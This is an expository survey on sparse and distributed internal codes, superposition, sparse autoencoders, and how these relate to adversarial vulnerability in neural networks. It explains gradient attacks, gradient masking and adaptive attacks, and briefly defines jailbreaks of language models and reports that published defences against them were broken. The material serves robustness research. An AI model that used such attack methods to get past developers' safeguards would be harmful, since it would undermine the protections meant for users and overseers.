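# Sparse and distributed internal codes and the robustness of neural networks

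## Sparse codes, distributed codes and the failures at issue

A neural network processes an image or a text in successive layers. Each layer consists of units (neurons, or channels in an image network), and each unit produces a number, its activation, in response to the input. Together, a layer's activations form the network's internal code, or representation, of that input. Two networks can do the same task equally well with very different codes. In a sparse code, only a few units are active for any one input. In a distributed code, many units are involved in representing each property the network detects, and a single unit may mean very little.

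Networks also fail in ways that people mostly do not. A change too faint to see can make a classifier mislabel an image, a little fog or blur can make it much less accurate, and an oddly worded request can get a chatbot to give instructions that its developers trained it to withhold. The form of a network's internal code may make such failures more or less likely. This matters in practice because researchers who study the insides of networks would like components that each respond to only one concept (monosemantic) rather than several unrelated ones (polysemantic). Some of them now train or rebuild models to make their internal workings easier to interpret, an approach one may call legibility training. If codes that are easier to interpret also made networks more prone to these failures, that would be a serious drawback.

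In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) set out competing expectations about which codes are more robust before testing them on image classifiers. A network in which a few units carry the decisive information could be more robust because a disturbance can do harm in only a few places, but so could one in which many units share the information, because damage to any one of them has less effect. Expectations also conflict for deliberate attacks. Spreading the information may give an attacker more directions in which to push, while concentrating it may create units so responsive that a push on one of them is enough.

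A network that withstands random damage may not withstand deliberate attack. Suppose it reads off a property by averaging 100 units that all carry it. Independent noise in the units partly cancels, so the noise in the average is typically a tenth as large as in a single unit. If an attacker shifts all 100 units by the same small amount in the same direction, nothing cancels and the average shifts by that amount. Real attackers change the input rather than the units, so how far they can shift the units together depends on the earlier layers and has to be tested by experiment.

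### Four meanings of "sparse"

"Sparse" most often means that few units are active on a given input. Networks with the ReLU function, which replaces every negative value with zero, have this property to some degree automatically. Most large language models use smoother functions, which produce many values near zero but no exact zeros, as Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*. To count inactive units in these models, researchers must first decide how close to zero a value has to be.

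"Sparse" can also mean that the units are class-selective, so that each responds much more to one class, such as goldfish, than to the others. Class selectivity describes one unit's responses to many inputs, while the count of active units describes many units' responses to one input. Neuroscientists call sparseness across inputs lifetime sparseness and sparseness across units population sparseness. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* applies the same formula to both.

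A code can have either property without the other. If a layer has four units and unit 1 fires on all four inputs while the others never fire, only a quarter of the units are active at any time, but the active unit is not selective. If all four units instead fire only on input 1, each is perfectly selective, but the whole layer is active on that input. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* reports a milder case in rats. Half of the recorded cells responded to none of the simple sounds and only a small fraction responded vigorously to any given tone, although the cells were broadly tuned to frequency.

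Third, a sparse network may be one with few non-zero weights. Weights are the fixed multipliers on the connections between units, so this kind of sparsity is the same for every input. It does not limit activity, because a unit with only three incoming connections can still fire on every image of every class.

Last, the features themselves may be rare. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, a dog's snout or a passage of French. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, model each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the layer's activations are $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the two directions. They call a feature sparse if it seldom occurs in the data. Most positions in an image contain no dog's head, and most words do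 not refer to Martin Luther King. This kind of sparsity is a property of the data and does not determine how the network represents the features.

### Two meanings of "distributed"

A feature may be distributed because many units hold copies of it, in which case losing a few copies does little harm. People who expect distributed codes to protect a network usually have this redundancy in mind.

A code may also be distributed because many features share each unit. In the extreme form, called superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. An active feature then adds a false signal, called interference, to the readout of other features, and an attacker may be able to exploit it. Redundancy, by contrast, uses many units for one feature. We can learn little from an experiment that finds distributed codes robust or fragile unless we know whether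 the network used redundancy or superposition.

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses small codes for coloured shapes, borrowed from a 1989 paper by Thorpe, to show how loosely the word "distributed" is used. With four colours and four shapes, a local code has sixteen units, one for each combination. A compositional code needs eight, four for colour and four for shape, with two active at a time. Many people would call this code distributed, since it takes two units to represent a green square, yet every unit is still monosemantic. A dense code needs only four units, because four on-off units have sixteen possible patterns, but a later layer cannot in general pick out "green" with a weighted sum of those units.

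Polysemantic units are weak evidence of superposition. If two features each have their own unit and the code is rotated by 45 degrees, both units respond to both features. But the features' directions stay at right angles, so there is no interference, and rotating back restores the original code. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore define superposition by directions, not units. A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other feature's direction, and a single decoder can still recover the value of every feature to within a stated error. Elhage and colleagues use the looser criterion of more features than dimensions.

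Rare features can naturally lead to a dense unit code. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four of them, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The features could share dimensions because features that seldom occur together seldom interfere. But at most one corner of a pentagon can lie on an axis of the plane, so at least four of the five features give both units a non-zero value, even when each occurs alone.

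The effect grows with size. Suppose 30 units store 400 features, each present in 1% of inputs, and each feature's direction runs across all 30 units. Inputs contain four features on average, and about 98% of inputs contain at least one. Practically every unit is therefore active on nearly all inputs, which makes the unit code almost as dense as it could be even though the features are very sparse.

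### Measures of selectivity, concentration and dimension

For class selectivity, Leavitt and Morcos average a unit's activation over all test images of each class and compare the largest of these class means with the mean of the rest:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

A unit with class means (1, 0, 0, 0) scores (1 − 0)/(1 + 0) = 1. With class means (1, 1, 0, 0), the mean of the rest is 1/3, and the unit scores (2/3)/(4/3) = 0.5. A unit with equal class means scores 0. Leavitt and Morcos treat the average of the index over all units as a measure of how sparse semantic information is. If a network classifies well even though its units score low, the class information must lie in combinations of units.

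They caution that the index is an imperfect measure of information, as the two example units show. If the four classes are equally common and the responses are free of noise, the unit that scores 0.5 splits the classes two against two and carries one bit about the class, while the unit that scores 1 splits them one against three and carries about 0.8 bits. Lowering selectivity therefore need not remove information from single units.

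For the concentration of activity on one input, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, use top-k energy. They square the activations in a vector $h$ and compute the share of the total that falls to the largest k percent of coordinates:

$$E_k = \frac{\sum_{j \in T} h_j^2}{h_1^2 + h_2^2 + \dots + h_d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates and $T$ is the set of those with the largest absolute values. In the vector (3, 1, 1, 1), the top quarter is the coordinate 3, which holds 9/12 = 75% of the energy. In (1, 1, 1, 1), the top quarter holds 25%. Multiplying the vector by a nonzero constant doesn't change these percentages, so the measure reflects how concentrated the energy is, regardless of overall strength.

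Szatkowski and colleagues take a more functional approach to the lack of zeros in language models' activations. They keep the largest entries of a vector until these make up a chosen share of the sum of absolute values, set the rest to zero, and test how well the model still performs. In (3, 1, 1, 1), the first entry makes up half of that sum, so a share of one half sets the other three entries to zero. Their "critical sparsity" is the highest proportion of entries that can be set to zero while the model keeps at least 99% of its performance. It measures how much activity a model can do without, which is related to, but different from, how concentrated the activity is.

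Representational dimension is a property of a layer over a whole set of inputs: the number of independent directions that account for most of the variation in its activations. Principal component analysis finds these directions in order of the variance along each, and Leavitt and Morcos count how many it takes to reach 95% of the total. The participation ratio avoids the choice of a threshold, as *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) notes. With $\lambda_i$ for the variance along the i-th direction, it is

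$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Suppose four directions have variances 8, 1, 1 and 0. The first accounts for 80% of the variance, the first two for 90% and the first three for all of it, so the 95% rule gives a dimension of 3. The participation ratio is 100/66, or about 1.5. Both figures are valid, but the 95% rule counts a weak direction in full if it is needed to reach the threshold, while the participation ratio discounts weak directions. According to *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025), if the participation ratio is used as the number of largest components to keep, those components typically cover 70–80% of the variance, so the participation ratio should be lower than a 95% count.

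The measured participation ratio also depends on the numbers of inputs and units. Chun and colleagues show that one over the measured value is about $1/P + 1/Q + 1/\gamma$ for $P$ inputs, $Q$ units and a true dimension $\gamma$, when all three are large. With 100 inputs, 100 units and a true dimension of 100, the measured value would be about 33. Studies that differ in sample size or layer width can therefore report different dimensions for codes with the same true dimension. Chun and colleagues offer a corrected estimator, but the older work on robustness predates it.

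Sparsity and low dimension are different properties, as two small cases show. If four inputs each activate a unit of their own, the code is about as sparse and selective as it can be, yet its variation fills three dimensions equally, the most that four points allow. If all the units rise and fall together, every unit is active but the dimension is 1. Dimension is a property of the space that the activations occupy, so rotating a code leaves it unchanged, but rotation can drastically alter selectivity and top-k energy, which are properties of the units. For example, the vector (1, 0) has all its energy in one coordinate, and after a 45-degree turn it has half in each. A correlation between dimension and these measures in trained networks is therefore an empirical finding.

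### Sparse autoencoders

When features do not line up with units, researchers need some way to estimate their directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train on the recorded activations of one layer of a larger model. In the notation of Shi and colleagues, it takes an activation vector $h$ with $m$ entries and computes

$$z = \sigma(Uh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + c$$

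The encoder $U$ and bias $b$, followed by a function $\sigma$ such as ReLU, turn $h$ into a much longer vector $z$, whose entries are called latents. The decoder $D$ produces $\hat{h}$, an approximation of $h$, by summing its columns weighted by the latents and adding a constant $c$. Each column of $D$ is a candidate feature direction, and the matching latent is an estimate of how strongly that feature is present.

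Training has to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping most latents at zero. The original recipe minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

in which the second term adds up the latents' absolute values and $\lambda$ sets the price of activity. This penalty has a side effect, shrinkage: as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains, it pushes every active latent towards zero, so that reported strengths are systematically too low. For a single feature of true strength 1 along a direction of unit length, the best value of the latent is $1 - \lambda/2$, which comes to 0.9 if $\lambda$ is 0.2. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest latents on each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so that a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. *Sparse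 but Wrong* (2025) describes BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art.

An SAE can turn a dense code into a sparse one. Suppose two units represent three features, whose directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) are 120 degrees apart. If only the second feature is present, with strength 1, the units' activations are −0.5 and 0.87, and neither alone identifies the feature. An encoder whose rows are the three directions computes (−0.5, 1, −0.5). ReLU turns this into (0, 1, 0), leaving one of the three latents active, and the decoder returns (−0.5, 0.87) exactly.

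Nobody knows the true feature directions in a real model, so sparse autoencoder (SAE) training has to find them, and it may fail. One latent can cover several features, or several latents can split one feature. The number of latents is a poor count of features because the researcher chooses it. Some studies of robust training instead use an entropy-based number of "effective features" computed from latent activity. Training also forces the latents to be sparse, so a sparse SAE code is not evidence that the model's own units are sparsely active.

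### The failures and how researchers score them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model err, without changing the correct answer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, require that the distance between an original image $x$ and an altered image $x'$ be small, and that the model's label for $x'$ differ from the true label of $x$. A common measure of distance is the largest change to any single pixel, and a common limit is 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, roughly eight of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. Researchers measure robustness as accuracy on attacked images at a stated limit. Accuracy is meaningless without that limit, because an attacker who can change everything can defeat any classifier.

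Corruption is undirected damage such as noise, blur or fog. Leavitt and Morcos measure its effect with Tiny ImageNetC and CIFAR10C, two sets of small test images with ready-made corruptions. They average accuracy over all types and severities of corruption, none of which is tailored to the model, and call this average-case robustness. They call resistance to adversarial examples worst-case robustness, which depends on the most harmful change an attacker can find for that particular model.

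A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Corruption is an artificial kind of shift, but shifts can also occur with unmodified data. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of unaltered photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong. Researchers measure a model's performance under a shift by its accuracy on the new data. They usually report its accuracy on data like the training data as well, because a model that was weak to begin with may lose little accuracy.

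A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do something it was trained to refuse. Unlike an adversarial image, it need not stay close to any original input, and the "error" it causes is a breach of the developer's rules. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted output. This rate depends on whether an attempt means a single try or several. If each try succeeds one time in ten, independently of the others, an attacker with ten tries gets through about 65% of the time. A person or another model must also judge which outputs are harmful. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examines 12 defences against jailbreaks and related attacks and reports that they share no unified evaluation procedure and that their robustness figures are not necessarily comparable.

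### Gradient attacks and the defences that mislead them

Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which indicates how the model's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. PGD starts from a point within the allowed distance of the original image, often a random one, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the error. Whenever a step leaves the allowed region, the method returns the image to the nearest permitted point, and it repeats the cycle many times:

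$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))\right)$$

Here $L$ is the error of a model with weights $\theta$ on the true label $y$, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ projects the result back onto the set $x+\mathcal{S}$ of permitted images. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single large step of the same kind. In adversarial training, developers use such attacks at each stage to search for the change that raises the error most, then adjust the weights to lower the error on the changed image.

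A model can resist PGD because of gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist nearby but the gradient is not useful for finding them. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) gives the example of a classifier with outputs so extreme that the computed gradient rounds to zero. Sparse codes may also mask gradients. A silent ReLU unit passes back no gradient, and a layer that keeps only its k largest activations blocks the gradient through all the others. A slightly larger change to the input might switch some of these units on, but the gradient does not reflect this, so an attack that only follows the gradient can miss it.

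Gradient masking is common. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 depended on it, and they defeated six of these completely and one partially. They also listed five warning signs: a one-step attack does better than a repeated one; an attack without access to the gradient does better than one that has it; an attack with no limit on distortion sometimes fails; raising the limit does not raise the success rate; and random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Later papers often took the absence of these signs as proof that a defence did not mask its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is a mistake, with a counterexample that passes the test but still masks its gradients.

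A better safeguard is the adaptive attack, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence. If a defence contains a step with no usable gradient, the tester runs it unchanged but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the defence adds randomness, the tester averages the gradient over many random draws. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences whose inventors had already attempted adaptive tests, and no single strategy would have worked against all of them. All 12 language-model defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* also proved vulnerable to stronger attacks than their developers had tried.

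## Theory and toy models of features that share directions

When features share directions, an attacker can disturb the readout of one feature by changing others that have nothing to do with it. The argument rests on the dot product of two vectors, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. For two directions of length 1, the dot product is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose a layer's activations are $h = a_1v_1 + \dots + a_nv_n$, where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction, with length 1. A later layer can read off feature $j$ by taking the dot product of $h$ with $v_j$:

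$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the correct answer and the sum is the interference, which is zero if all the directions are at right angles.

On ordinary inputs the sum is usually small, because most of the $a_i$ are zero and the remaining terms have mixed signs and partly cancel. A network can also subtract a small constant from the readout before a ReLU, which removes weak false signals. None of this protects against an attacker who chooses the $a_i$, because the attacker can slightly raise every feature that overlaps positively with feature $j$ and slightly lower every feature that overlaps negatively, so that all the terms have the same sign. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add that the damage can build up through a network, because false activations in one layer become inputs to the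 next.

Suppose feature $j$ overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 or −0.1 each. An ordinary input that contains four of them at strength 0.5 typically produces interference of about 0.1. An attacker who changes all 100 by 0.05, with signs chosen so that the effects add up, produces interference of 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. To get the same effect directly, the attacker would have to change feature $j$ itself by 0.5, which would alter what the input contains.

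More generally, if the attacker can make any change of total length $\epsilon$, the largest shift in the readout is $\epsilon$ times the square root of the sum of the feature's squared overlaps, including its overlap of 1 with itself. When $n$ directions spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, that sum equals $n/m$, the number of features per dimension. For the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, the sum is 2.5, so the largest shift is about 1.6 times what it would be without superposition. With four features per dimension, the largest shift is twice what it would be without superposition.

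### An attack on four classes

A toy classifier receives four numbers, the evidence for each of four classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses the four numbers into two activations, using the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) for classes 1 to 4. Each class's score, or logit, is the dot product of the activations with that class's direction, and the network's output is the class with the highest logit. Classes 1 and 3 share an axis, as do classes 2 and 4, so the first activation is the evidence for class 1 minus that for class 3, and the second is the evidence for class 2 minus that for class 4.

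The attacker adds 0.1 × (−1, 1, 1, −1), a change of length 0.2:

| | Evidence | Logits with two dimensions | Logits with four dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.4, −0.7, −0.4) | (0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1) |
| After | (0.7, 0.6, 0.2, 0.0) | (0.5, 0.6, −0.5, −0.6) | (0.7, 0.6, 0.2, 0.0) |

Class 1 still has the most evidence after the change, 0.7 against 0.6, but the two-dimensional network now outputs class 2. A network with four dimensions can give each class its own direction, and it still outputs class 1 after the same change.

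In two dimensions, the attack moves the logit of class 1 from 0.3 above that of class 2 to 0.1 below it, a shift of 0.4. Half of this shift comes from changing the evidence for classes 1 and 2, and half from raising the evidence for class 3 and lowering it for class 4, although neither of those classes is in contention. In four dimensions, only changes to the evidence for classes 1 and 2 affect the gap. Even the best attack of length 0.2, which changes only that evidence, narrows the gap by 0.28 and just fails. The direction of the change also matters a great deal, since a random change of the same length would fool the two-dimensional network only about 7% of the time.

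The network can also err without an attacker. Evidence of (0.8, 0.5, 0.6, 0) gives logits of 0.2 for class 1 and 0.5 for class 2, so the network picks class 2 even though the evidence for class 1 is stronger. If classes 1 and 3 rarely occur together, such inputs hardly affect average accuracy, and training does little to prevent the error.

### Vulnerability as superposition forms

Elhage and colleagues tested the argument on their small compression networks, which try to reconstruct the original features from fewer dimensions. They let an attack change the input by up to a tenth of the average input's length and measured how much this worsened the reconstruction. Gradient attacks did poorly when features were very rare, because the output ReLUs were zero about 99% of the time, which masked the gradient. They therefore used the network's weights to calculate the best attack on each feature,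 and chose the one that did the most harm.

Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data would not necessarily help. Because the training objective rewards average accuracy, the best solution may still be to store extra features in overlapping directions, even with unlimited data of this kind. Elhage and colleagues also briefly tried adversarial training, which reduced superposition but removed it entirely only when the attacks reached 80% of the input's length. They were hesitant to say how far these results explain adversarial examples in practice.

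Gorton and Lewis repeated and extended the experiment with 100 equally important features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks with feature densities from 100% down to 10%, where density is the probability that a given feature is present in an input. To measure superposition, they summed the squared lengths of all the feature directions and divided by the number of dimensions. The sum approximates the number of features the network stores, because the direction of a stored feature has a length close to 1 and that of a dropped feature has a length close to 0.

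As density fell, superposition and vulnerability both rose. When Gorton and Lewis calculated attacks from the weights, the correlation between the two was about 0.99. For their main results, they used a more conventional attack, which adds a little noise to the input and then takes one step along the gradient. Under this attack, vulnerability still rose overall but dipped sharply where the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs.

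Gorton and Lewis conjecture that the dip occurs because some arrangements of features are harder to attack than others with the same number of features per dimension. The dip may also come from the attack itself. In an opposite pair, an active feature pushes its partner's readout below zero, so the partner's ReLU outputs zero and part of the gradient is hidden from the attack. The correlation of 0.99 under the calculated attack makes a large dip there unlikely, which would fit this second explanation, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

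A more basic difficulty is that feature density is a property of the data. Networks trained at different densities face different tasks, and Gorton and Lewis also tested them on different inputs. They acknowledge this but expect it to work against their result, since inputs with fewer active features leave fewer ReLUs open to attack. That is plausible, but they did not measure it. Their adversarially trained toy networks support the result better, because superposition and vulnerability both fall while density stays the same.

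### Calculating the best attack

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the argument to make a prediction about individual attacks. In their task, which is like the four-class example, an input holds one or more pieces of evidence for each class, most of them zero, and the correct class has the largest total. A matrix $W_e$ compresses the input $x$ into activations $h = W_e x$, and the logit of class $c$ is $w_c \cdot h$, where $w_c$ is the direction the network has learned for that class. The trained networks were more than 95% accurate.

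Researchers can recompute the correct answer to the task after an attack, and Stevinson and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it left that answer unchanged. With photographs, researchers usually have to assume that a small change leaves the correct label intact.

The best attack follows in a few lines. Let $s$ be the class that the network currently chooses and $t$ the class that the attacker wants. A change $\delta$ to the input moves the activations by $W_e\delta$, so it raises the logit of $t$ relative to that of $s$ by

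$$(w_t - w_s) \cdot W_e\delta = g \cdot \delta, \qquad g = W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, and it reaches that limit only when they point the same way. The best change of length $\epsilon$ is therefore

$$\delta^* = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

In the four-class example, $w_t - w_s$ is (−1, 1). Its dot products with the four class directions give $g$ = (−1, 1, 1, −1), the same pattern as the attack above. Each input changes in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with $w_t - w_s$. If one class is at right angles to all the others, the formula predicts that an attack between two other classes will not change that class's inputs. Stevinson and colleagues found this when they forced a network to keep one class separate.

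They then ran PGD on trained networks and measured the cosine similarity between the attacks it found and those the formula predicts. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It averaged 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, while random directions scored about 0. Adding a ReLU to the output made almost no difference in the two larger settings. An attack that estimates the gradient from small trial changes scored 0.86 and 0.79 in those settings, and one that uses no gradient scored 0.55 in the largest.

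These similarities are weaker evidence for superposition than they may appear. In a linear network, $g$ is the gradient of the difference between the two logits, so any attack that follows the gradient should end up close to $\delta^*$ whether or not directions overlap. Shi and colleagues likewise point out that the formula alone does not identify superposition as the source of the vulnerability. Other experiments are needed to test whether the best attack, which the formula gives, succeeds because the directions overlap.

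### Removing and increasing the overlap

In the most direct test, Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes. The network learned directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial example at any size they tried. An attack could still change the network's answer, but only by actually giving another class the most evidence.

They also kept the number of dimensions fixed and increased the number of classes. Independent researchers repeated this and the other toy experiments in 2026. The table shows the percentage of correct answers under attack in both:

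| Classes per dimension | Original, 2 dimensions | Replication, 2 dimensions | Original, 5 dimensions | Replication, 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

The 98.7% and 92.0% in the first row are below 100%, which seems to conflict with the finding that no attacks succeeded. The scoring may explain this. If an attack really gives another class the most evidence, the result is not an adversarial example, but it still lowers the score when the original label counts as correct.

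More classes could make the task harder to defend even without any overlap, since the leading classes may be closer together. But this cannot explain most of the decline, because ten classes in five dimensions were far more robust than eight classes in two dimensions (87.2% against 11.1% in the original and 70.5% against 18.7% in the replication). The extra width may also have helped in other ways. Shi and colleagues note a related limit of the experiment with equal numbers of classes and dimensions, which changes the width relative to the class count. When there are more classes than dimensions, removing the overlap requires changing the width or the class count.

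The replication confirmed the overall trend but not every magnitude. With two dimensions, its networks were more robust than the original ones, which the replicators attribute to training for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000. With five dimensions, most of their figures were lower, which they attribute to a stronger attack with larger steps, random starting points and five restarts. The original paper describes this setting, but its released code lacks it. When they ran the released code with five dimensions, accuracy under attack rose slightly from 95.0% at one class per dimension to 97.0% at two, then fell to 66.4% at three and 36.7% at four. The rate at which robustness falls therefore depends on details of training and attack, but the large drop at three or four classes per dimension appears every time.

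The replicators found a cosine similarity of 1.00 between PGD attacks and the formula in all three settings. They think the original figures were a little lower because the original search stopped as soon as the network's answer changed. As a stricter comparison, they measured random directions that happen to fool the network. These had similarities of 0.64, 0.43 and 0.21 with the formula in the three settings, compared with about 0 for random directions in general, so any successful attack would partly match the formula. Without superposition, their attacks still matched the formula but failed to change the answer. With superposition, attacks succeeded more often between pairs of classes whose directions interfered more, which is stronger evidence than the similarities that the vulnerability is linked to the overlap.

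Two networks with the same amount of compression can need different attacks. For example, both might represent three classes in two dimensions, with class 1 at (1, 0) and class 2 at (0, 1). If class 3 lies halfway between them, its direction is at right angles to (−1, 1), so the best attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change class 3's input. If class 3 points along (1, −1) instead, its direction is opposite to the attack, so the attack lowers class 3's input more than class 1's.

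### Why an attack on one network may fool another

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another trained separately. Superposition can explain this if both networks arrange their features in the same way. Suppose the second network's feature directions are a rotated copy of the first's. Rotation leaves every dot product unchanged, so $g$ and the best attack are the same for both networks, though their units may look entirely different.

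Elhage and colleagues had suggested that correlations in the data might produce such shared arrangements. To test this, Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of data. In the first, the inputs were independent. In the second, the classes came in pairs whose inputs were active together, and in the third, the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together. For each kind of data, the researchers compared 45 pairs of networks.

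With independent inputs, the networks arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. This share rose to 33% with paired classes and 98% with the ring. For six classes in two dimensions, the correlation between two networks' patterns of overlap also rose, from 0.18 with independent inputs to 0.47 with paired classes and 0.92 with the ring. The replication found the same order, but the magnitudes differed for the paired and ring data, which the replicators attributed to different parameter choices.

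It also qualified the account of how correlations affect the arrangement of features. Stevinson and colleagues propose that features which are often active together move apart to avoid interfering, as paired classes did in their networks. The replicators varied how often the two classes in a pair were active together and how many dimensions the network had. When the network had more than enough dimensions, the two classes stayed close to right angles. When it had too few and the pairing was strong, they moved together, until all the classes had merged into about three directions.

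Elhage and colleagues had seen the same order of preference in their reconstruction networks. The networks represented correlated features at right angles when they had enough dimensions, in similar directions when they did not, and as one merged feature when dimensions were scarcest. In the merged case, the network stores roughly the sum of the two features and loses the difference between them. This causes a different failure from the attack in the four-class example. A change that really turns an input from one class into its partner may barely alter the activations, so the network can miss it.

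### Sufficient, not necessary

Stevinson and colleagues show that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples in these networks, but say they have not shown that it is necessary. They expect an attack to exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest change, so interference may dominate where dimensions are scarce and matter less elsewhere. Gorton and Lewis consider it a serious possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples in general, but concede that they cannot measure how much it contributes in real networks without a way to change it directly.

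A network can be vulnerable without any superposition. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concludes that even a linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions. Suppose a single readout computes a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image, with each weight either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker changes every number by 0.031 in the direction of its weight's sign, the readout shifts by 3,072 × 0.031 × 0.01, or about 0.95. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically shift it by less than 0.02. This example has only one feature, so the shift cannot come from interference between features.

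Training may also produce fragile networks when more robust ones exist. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves, for a simplified setting, that gradient descent tends to make each hidden unit respond to a weighted average of several useful features. The resulting network classifies ordinary inputs perfectly but is fooled by small adversarial changes that other possible networks would resist. Several features share each unit, as in superposition, but here the sharing comes from gradient descent's tendency to average features, so adding dimensions would not necessarily prevent it.

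The toy models also let an attacker manipulate the network's inputs more directly than usual, because each input number is itself a feature or a piece of evidence that the attacker can raise or lower. An attacker can change only the pixels given to an image classifier, and whether a small change activates the right combination of features depends on all the layers in between. Stevinson and colleagues report that attacks on image classifiers with narrow final layers also follow the pattern of overlap. Shi and colleagues nonetheless conclude that it is unresolved whether deep networks in general need superposition to be vulnerable, or how often superposition causes their vulnerability.

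### Rival explanations

The linear explanation holds that networks behave nearly linearly close to an ordinary input, so many tiny changes add up. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) disputed this explanation but described it as the generally accepted one at the time. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted how many of them a straight line from an image crosses. Lines in the direction of an FGSM attack crossed more pieces than lines in random directions. The strict version of the linear explanation requires an adversarial example to lie on the same linear piece as the original image, but these counts imply that it usually does not. A looser version could still hold, because the network's output can change almost linearly across many pieces if the slope changes little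 from one to the next.

Linearity and superposition are compatible. The formula for the best attack comes from a linear network, and the overlaps between features in that formula determine which inputs the attacker should change. Stevinson and colleagues regard their account as a refinement in which linearity makes gradient attacks work and the arrangement of features determines which directions are sensitive.

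Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, instead place the cause in the data. They argue that ordinary datasets contain patterns that predict the correct label well but can be reversed by a small change to the input. People don't notice these "non-robust features", but a network trained only for accuracy will use them, so an attacker can mislead it by changing them.

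The best-known evidence is an experiment with images that look mislabelled. Researchers take a picture of a dog, for example, alter it slightly until a trained network classifies it as a cat, and label it "cat". A new network trained only on such pictures does well above chance on ordinary, correctly labelled images, so the alterations must contain information about real cats. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this result, even when the new label was always the next class in the list. With those labels, a network that relied on the visible content would learn to give consistently wrong answers.

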